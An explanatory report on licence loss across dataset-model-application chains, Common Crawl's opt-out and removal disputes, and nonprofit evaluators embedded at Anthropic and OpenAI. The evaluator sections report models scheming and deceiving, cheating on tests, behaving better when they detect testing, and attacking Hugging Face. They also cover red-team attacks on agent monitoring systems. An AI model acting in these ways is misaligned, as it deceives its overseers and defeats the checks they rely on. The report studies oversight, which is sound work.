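In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains to measure what happens to licences as people build on one another's work. Each chain runs from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on GitHub that uses the model. The researchers grouped the licences by their requirements. For example, permissive licences require little more than credit, while share-alike licences require anything built on the work to carry the same terms.

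In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with its owner. Yet when a chain began with an unlicensed dataset, the model had a definite licence 88.8% of the time. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model for comparing sentences that 1,656 applications use, is labelled with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms. A small group of popular datasets, a tenth of those without a licence, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licence appeared at the model stage.

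In the 87,639 chains where all three items had a recognizable licence, the researchers counted a type of licence as surviving if the application at the end still carried it. Permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time, while every type that imposes obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for instance, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains.

Licences written for machine learning, such as RAIL, passed from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use the model have dropped the licence. Software licences that require derived programs to stay open passed from model to application in 39.0% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for tracking these licences for decades.

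These figures are based on labels and do not prove breaches. An application's label may cover only its own code, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face may not be redistributing it, so some of the missing labels could be lawful. Popular datasets are also counted many times: ImageNet, for example, is linked to 1,709 applications through 243 models.

The sample is limited because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The study also excludes closed models, so it cannot show how a frontier lab treats a licence once it has the dataset. But outsiders are even less likely to spot a breach in a closed model. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restrict access instead of relying on a label.

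### robots.txt and the opt-out registry

A website can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a plain text file that a well-behaved crawler reads before it fetches anything else. Two lines are enough to exclude Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second lists the addresses it should avoid (a single slash means the whole site). A crawler can ignore these instructions, but Common Crawl's policy is to obey them.

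Robots.txt rules can apply to individual crawlers, so a newspaper that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot can still have its articles reach OpenAI's training data through Common Crawl. Publishers seem to have noticed this gap. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the share of the top 1,000 websites that block GPTBot rose from 5% in August 2023 to more than 35% a year later, and by late 2025 CCBot had become the crawler they blocked most.

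With each crawl, Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it collected. A lab could use them to drop sites that barred its own crawler, but it doesn't have to.

Opting out can harm both publishers and archives. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026) cites research in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits, although they may have been losing readers anyway. Common Crawl has told businesses that they need to be in AI training data to stay visible as people turn to AI assistants. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, had found more than 340 local US news sites limiting the Internet Archive's access to their stories. Major publishers had started doing this because they feared AI companies would take training data from the Archive's copies.

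In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a registry of every site whose owner had sent it a legal request to opt out. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of the data had not known about the requests. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that one entry, from the trade association News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news websites. A lab can use the registry to remove those sites from older crawls, but Common Crawl doesn't require this.

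### The dispute over the stored pages

Neither robots.txt nor the registry removes pages already in the archive. On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had misled publishers about this. PPC Land summarizes the evidence:

- The *New York Times* asked for its articles to be removed in July 2023 and said that November that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner found many of them still in the archive.
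- The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of the material was gone. Other publishers heard 50%, then 70%, then 80%.
- The storage records showed no change to any content file since 2016.
- The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, though most of those crawls contained its articles. More than 1,000 other domains had similar false results, and at least one publisher had relied on the tool.

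In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) replied for Common Crawl the same day and denied lying to anyone. He wrote that editing the archive's files after publication would break their integrity. Instead, Common Crawl leaves a publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools. He also wrote that nobody had claimed the work was complete.

This confirms Reisner's main finding that the old articles are still there, but it doesn't explain how Common Crawl's lawyer could say that half of the Danish material was gone from files that nobody edits. Common Crawl could replace each file with a version that omits the articles, but it would have to rewrite a great many files and rebuild its indexes. Copies that people had already downloaded would still contain the articles.

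Skrenta and Reisner's disagreement over paywalls is partly about wording. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from people who haven't paid. CCBot never runs that code, so it saves the whole text. The archive therefore holds articles readers normally have to buy, as Reisner says, even though Skrenta is right that the crawler doesn't log in to sites.

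In April 2026, News Media Alliance complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that some member publishers had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. It asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request, forbid AI use of the archive in its terms, and cut off users who broke that rule. The existing terms don't forbid AI training, but they make users responsible for legal claims that arise from it. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had joined the effort.

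The letter also disputed Common Crawl's account of its funding. Skrenta had written that donors, some of them AI companies, covered only "a small fraction" of its operating needs. The News Media Alliance calculated from tax filings that more than 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors tied to AI companies or data brokers. Both claims could be true if most of Common Crawl's budget comes from reserves or other income.

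In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop copying members' protected content and remove what it already had. Tobitt reports that the trade body's lawyers were also considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Digital Content Next argued in the letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so crawlers should ask permission first. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, but told a Common Crawl forum that the organization was helping to develop standards for websites to state their preferences. Search Engine Journal's *US publishers demand Common Crawl stop scraping their content* points out that such standards would still leave it to publishers to object.

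Common Crawl has released a new crawl every month since then, and its blog lists no reply to either letter. Some publishers are trying contract law instead. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a plan to add website terms that allow copying only for search, then bill AI companies that ignore them. German courts have disagreed on whether crawlers must heed such terms.

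Common Crawl could set terms for the labs. Baack suggested that it require AI developers to disclose when they use its data, which would cost Common Crawl nothing and help outsiders trace what went into a model. Skrenta told Reisner he had read the proposal and did not plan to adopt it, saying, "We can't police that whole thing." OpenAI and Anthropic now name Common Crawl in public summaries of their training data because EU law requires them to publish a summary.

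### Wikimedia Enterprise

A supplier that wants to charge for access needs to offer something that buyers can't download for free. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, gives away complete copies of the encyclopedia's text. In 2021 it launched a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, for companies that use the text heavily. Buyers get a live stream of edits, frequent full copies, articles in a format that programs can read easily, and a guaranteed level of service.

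Google was the first paying customer, in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The foundation has a practical reason to charge. In April 2025, it reported that people and bots were using 50% more bandwidth to download images and other media than in January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the foundation has to fetch from its central servers.

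Wikimedia Enterprise's public description covers speed, format and reliability, and mentions no conditions on the safety of customers' models. The Wikimedia Foundation has mainly asked AI companies to credit Wikipedia and pay for heavy use. If it made safety testing a condition of access to the live feed, a lab that objected could still get the articles from the free copies, though less conveniently and with later updates.

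Wikipedia's free copies carry a licence that requires credit and share-alike terms. Jewitt and colleagues found 4,849 chains leading from a Wikipedia dataset to an application, and only 86 (1.8%) kept the dataset's original licence terms intact to the end.

### The removal of Books3 and the Pile

In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance demanded the removal of Books3, the collection of pirated books inside the Pile. The file had been circulating with the permissive MIT software licence, although whoever applied it had no rights to the books. The Eye, a volunteer archive that hosted Books3 and the Pile for EleutherAI, took both down, and Hugging Face disabled its copy of Books3.

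Anthropic and Meta already had copies of the books before the removal. Users soon posted versions of the Pile without Books3 and some other copyrighted parts, but full copies continued to circulate through file-sharing. Jewitt and colleagues still linked 2,139 applications to the Pile through models trained on it. LAION had the same problem with copies of LAION-5B.

A lawsuit can lead to the destruction of copies that a takedown cannot remove. In the *Bartz* settlement, for example, Anthropic agreed to destroy files from two pirate libraries. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, but it did not cover Books3 or require Anthropic to destroy any model.

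Academics lost more than the labs did when the complete Pile was removed from its original host. Researchers can no longer get it there to study how it shaped EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI gained no influence from the removal, because an outside group had demanded it and nobody was offering to restore the data in return for anything.

### What a lab would lose if Common Crawl stopped

Labs rely on Common Crawl more openly than on any other supplier, so a threat to shut it down might seem to carry some weight. Suppose it closed after publishing the November 2026 crawl.

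Labs would keep whatever they had already downloaded. Paris and colleagues count more than 90 crawls since 2013, and Common Crawl puts the total at over 300 billion pages. A large company could easily store the text. If every crawl were the size of November's, the compressed text of 90 crawls would take up about 540 TiB, which would fit on about twenty 30-terabyte hard disks. A developer without its own copies could use a corpus built from the crawls, such as FineWeb. Common Crawl has also put parts of the archive on Hugging Face since April 2026, though it could delete those copies.

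The main loss would be the new pages from later crawls. This table shows how many addresses in the last three crawls had not appeared in an earlier one. The September and October figures come from Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

| 2026 crawl | Pages | New addresses | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2.17 billion | 587.2 million | 27% |
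| October | 2.16 billion | 830.1 million | 38% |
| November | 2.20 billion | 767.9 million | 35% |

About a third of each crawl, or roughly 730 million addresses a month, is new. A year without crawls would leave out about 8.7 billion new addresses, equal to 3% of the pages in the archive.

That percentage is only a rough guide. The archive's total includes repeat visits to the same pages, so the loss would be a larger share of distinct pages. A new address may also hold old text, such as a copy of a story that has moved, and an address the crawler has visited before may hold new text, such as a newspaper's daily front page.

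A frontier lab could collect most of the missing pages itself. Fetching 730 million pages a month means about 280 a second, and Common Crawl, with a small staff, fetches pages at more than six times that rate during a crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic already run crawlers. Nearly 80% of AI companies' crawling in mid-2025 was for training, according to figures from the web services company Cloudflare, cited by PPC Land.

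A lab's crawler would miss pages that disappeared before it reached them, and pages on sites that block the lab but admit CCBot. Fewer sites probably do that now, since so many block CCBot too. If the lab's crawler missed a fifth of the new addresses, the year's loss would fall to about 1.7 billion.

A lab might also be able to buy some of what it missed. The *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, a browser and search engine company, of selling scraped news to AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

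Most university groups can neither crawl on that scale nor afford to buy pages, so if Common Crawl closed, they would have to rely on increasingly old crawls. If Common Crawl threatened to close unless the labs adopted some safety measure, it would therefore mainly be threatening the researchers it was founded to serve.

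## Nonprofit evaluators with access to unreleased models

An outside evaluator is harder for a frontier lab to replace than Common Crawl, since the lab could crawl most of the missing pages itself if Common Crawl closed. Customers, officials and other labs give weight to the evaluator's judgement of a model's safety because the lab did not write it. But the evaluator cannot start until the lab gives it access to the model, so each side can withhold something the other wants.

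Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo's example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems in the summer of 2026. The problem arose so early in development that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

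In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier lab to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also host embedded assessors.

### How an assessment proceeds

Before an evaluation begins, the evaluator and the lab agree on the research questions, staff, access and right to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

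Transluce's staff will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and records of earlier training and test runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

Evaluators with access to unreleased models have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

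Some evaluations give a model tasks, as METR does to measure its time horizon, while others check the company's reasoning. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's staff read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The company then reads the evaluator's draft and may ask for cuts. Anthropic made five redactions in the sabotage report itself, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR (2026) gave an opinion on each, and thought disclosing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. This outside review is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

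Publication is the last step in these evaluations, and it may not happen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month. The companies received private reports and approved what METR could disclose before it published a joint report. They could also leave the pilot without an announcement. That probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part, but it also means that a lab with bad results could have kept them out of the public report by leaving.

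### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like". Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

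OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor and lab | Legal form | What it examines | A notable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | Risks from Anthropic's models and from AI-assisted research | Anthropic cannot veto reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
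| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Began under a nonprofit sponsor | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm what its staff tell Apollo, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Company | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

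Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also look for it in OpenAI's internal use of its models and check whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports.

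OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company trained a model carelessly, because that is less useful to criminals.

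OpenAI's right to redact has limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report.

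The committee's copy matters most for the internal-only models. If Transluce finds that one of these models deceives its users, it can tell the committee but not the public. Yet internal models are a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside a lab.

A lab can also limit an assessment by deciding whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships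 over time.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's September promise, although he welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

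Either lab can still end an arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If OpenAI lost interest after six weeks, Transluce could do little beyond saying so publicly.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

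METR accepts free use of the labs' models and describes the amount as significant. It needs the models for its tests, but it also uses them for research and engineering, so its costs would rise if a lab withdrew this free access. METR discloses this and promises to report any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot either. OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and desks. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

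Apollo, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Companies pay their financial auditors, and a field that relies on donors may never have enough staff to examine every lab. But financial auditors work under professional rules and legal liability that AI evaluators mostly lack. Until they have something similar, refusing the lab's money is a simple protection that outsiders can understand. The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed how quickly undisclosed funding can damage trust in a test.

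Goodfire has the most obvious conflict of interest among OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report in the technology publication The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, because its researchers will help debug training runs, but outsiders should give its public findings less weight than those of an evaluator with nothing to sell.

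### What outside findings have changed

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case in which an outside warning preceded a change to a model. According to Anthropic's May 2025 safety report, Apollo tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, saying the problem was largely gone. Anthropic's own testers had also found serious faults in early versions, so the improvement can't be credited to Apollo alone.

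Evaluators have also tested the safeguards around models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group. It also revealed several new weaknesses. Such findings are easy to act on, because an engineer can fix a specific vulnerability without accepting the evaluator's wider views on risk.

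Government testers have had a similar effect. Anthropic says feedback from the American and British AI institutes helps it strengthen its defences against sophisticated misuse. Those institutes bring knowledge of national security that few nonprofits have.

In other cases the evaluator changed the lab's evidence about risk rather than the model. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, and later published the recommendations with OpenAI's follow-up. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published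 reviews of both the original and the anticipated revision to show readers what had changed.

An outside evaluator's concerns do not always delay a release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. METR still noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests to raise its score. OpenAI released both models and denied compromising on safety. METR has since completed pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models were released, but a release after a reassuring result doesn't show whether a worrying one would have stopped it.

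*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This was the largest slowdown on record. METR investigated one of the incidents, the Hugging Face attack, but the damage was public before METR published its report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

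METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

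METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

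Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason if faster rivals are dangerous. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

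The inside access exposed a gap in what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

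METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for the second judgment.

NPR reports that METR's findings raised concern among AI researchers about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field are calling for regulation. METR's judgement had an effect outside Anthropic even though most of the evidence was missing. An evaluator can put pressure on a lab through other people who trust its findings, which a supplier of text or software can rarely do.

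### Whether the access lends labs unearned credibility

Gyges, who writes the Very Sane AI newsletter, published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) a few days after Amodei's proposal. Gyges answers "No" because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

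On this view, an evaluator can make matters worse. If the public thinks METR polices Anthropic, it may see less need for a regulator that actually could. An evaluator also has a reason to soften its reports, even if the lab never threatens it, because it needs access to do its work and a harsh report could jeopardize the next agreement.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, offers a partial reply. She thinks talk of "verifying" labs' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to check and the science is too young. In her view, evaluators should investigate open questions and publish their evidence so that readers can form their own judgement. This would also let other scientists spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the labs. She thinks METR got fairly close to this standard in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

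Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of that standard because of redactions. An evaluator's right to say that evidence is missing is still valuable, and Apollo regards this "meta-transparency" as essential to its OpenAI pilot. Readers who know that evidence is missing can be more careful, but they can't know what it would have shown, and they have to trust METR for the report's most important figures.

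Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who proposed the scale of release options, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

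Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic, but "meaningful check" is a demanding standard. METR's corrections to two risk reports show that an evaluator can catch errors and flattering summaries. Nobody knows yet whether an evaluator would publish a finding that seriously hurt a lab, or whether the lab would then keep giving the evaluator access.

### Making outside tests compulsory

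Amodei's comparison with banks omits the main difference, which is that the law requires banks to admit supervisors. The White House accord is only a pledge, and existing AI laws mostly don't require labs to admit outsiders.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers may do this themselves, but the code of practice that accompanies the Act asks companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators too. It makes exceptions, for instance if a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

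A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower 2025 law, SB 53, required large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators had helped assess a new model. A developer that had used none could comply by disclosing that.

If the law required labs to give evaluators access, a lab could no longer shut out an evaluator for an unwelcome report. That alone would not make the evaluator independent, because labs would tend to choose lenient testers if they could choose and pay their own. The law would also have to settle who picks the evaluator and who can see the unredacted report.

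Governments could do the testing themselves, but they need skilled staff and enough time with each model. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, criticized governments' existing tests. Nonprofits can supply some of the missing expertise, as METR does for the European AI Office. The office helps enforce the AI Act and, unlike METR, has legal powers over the labs.
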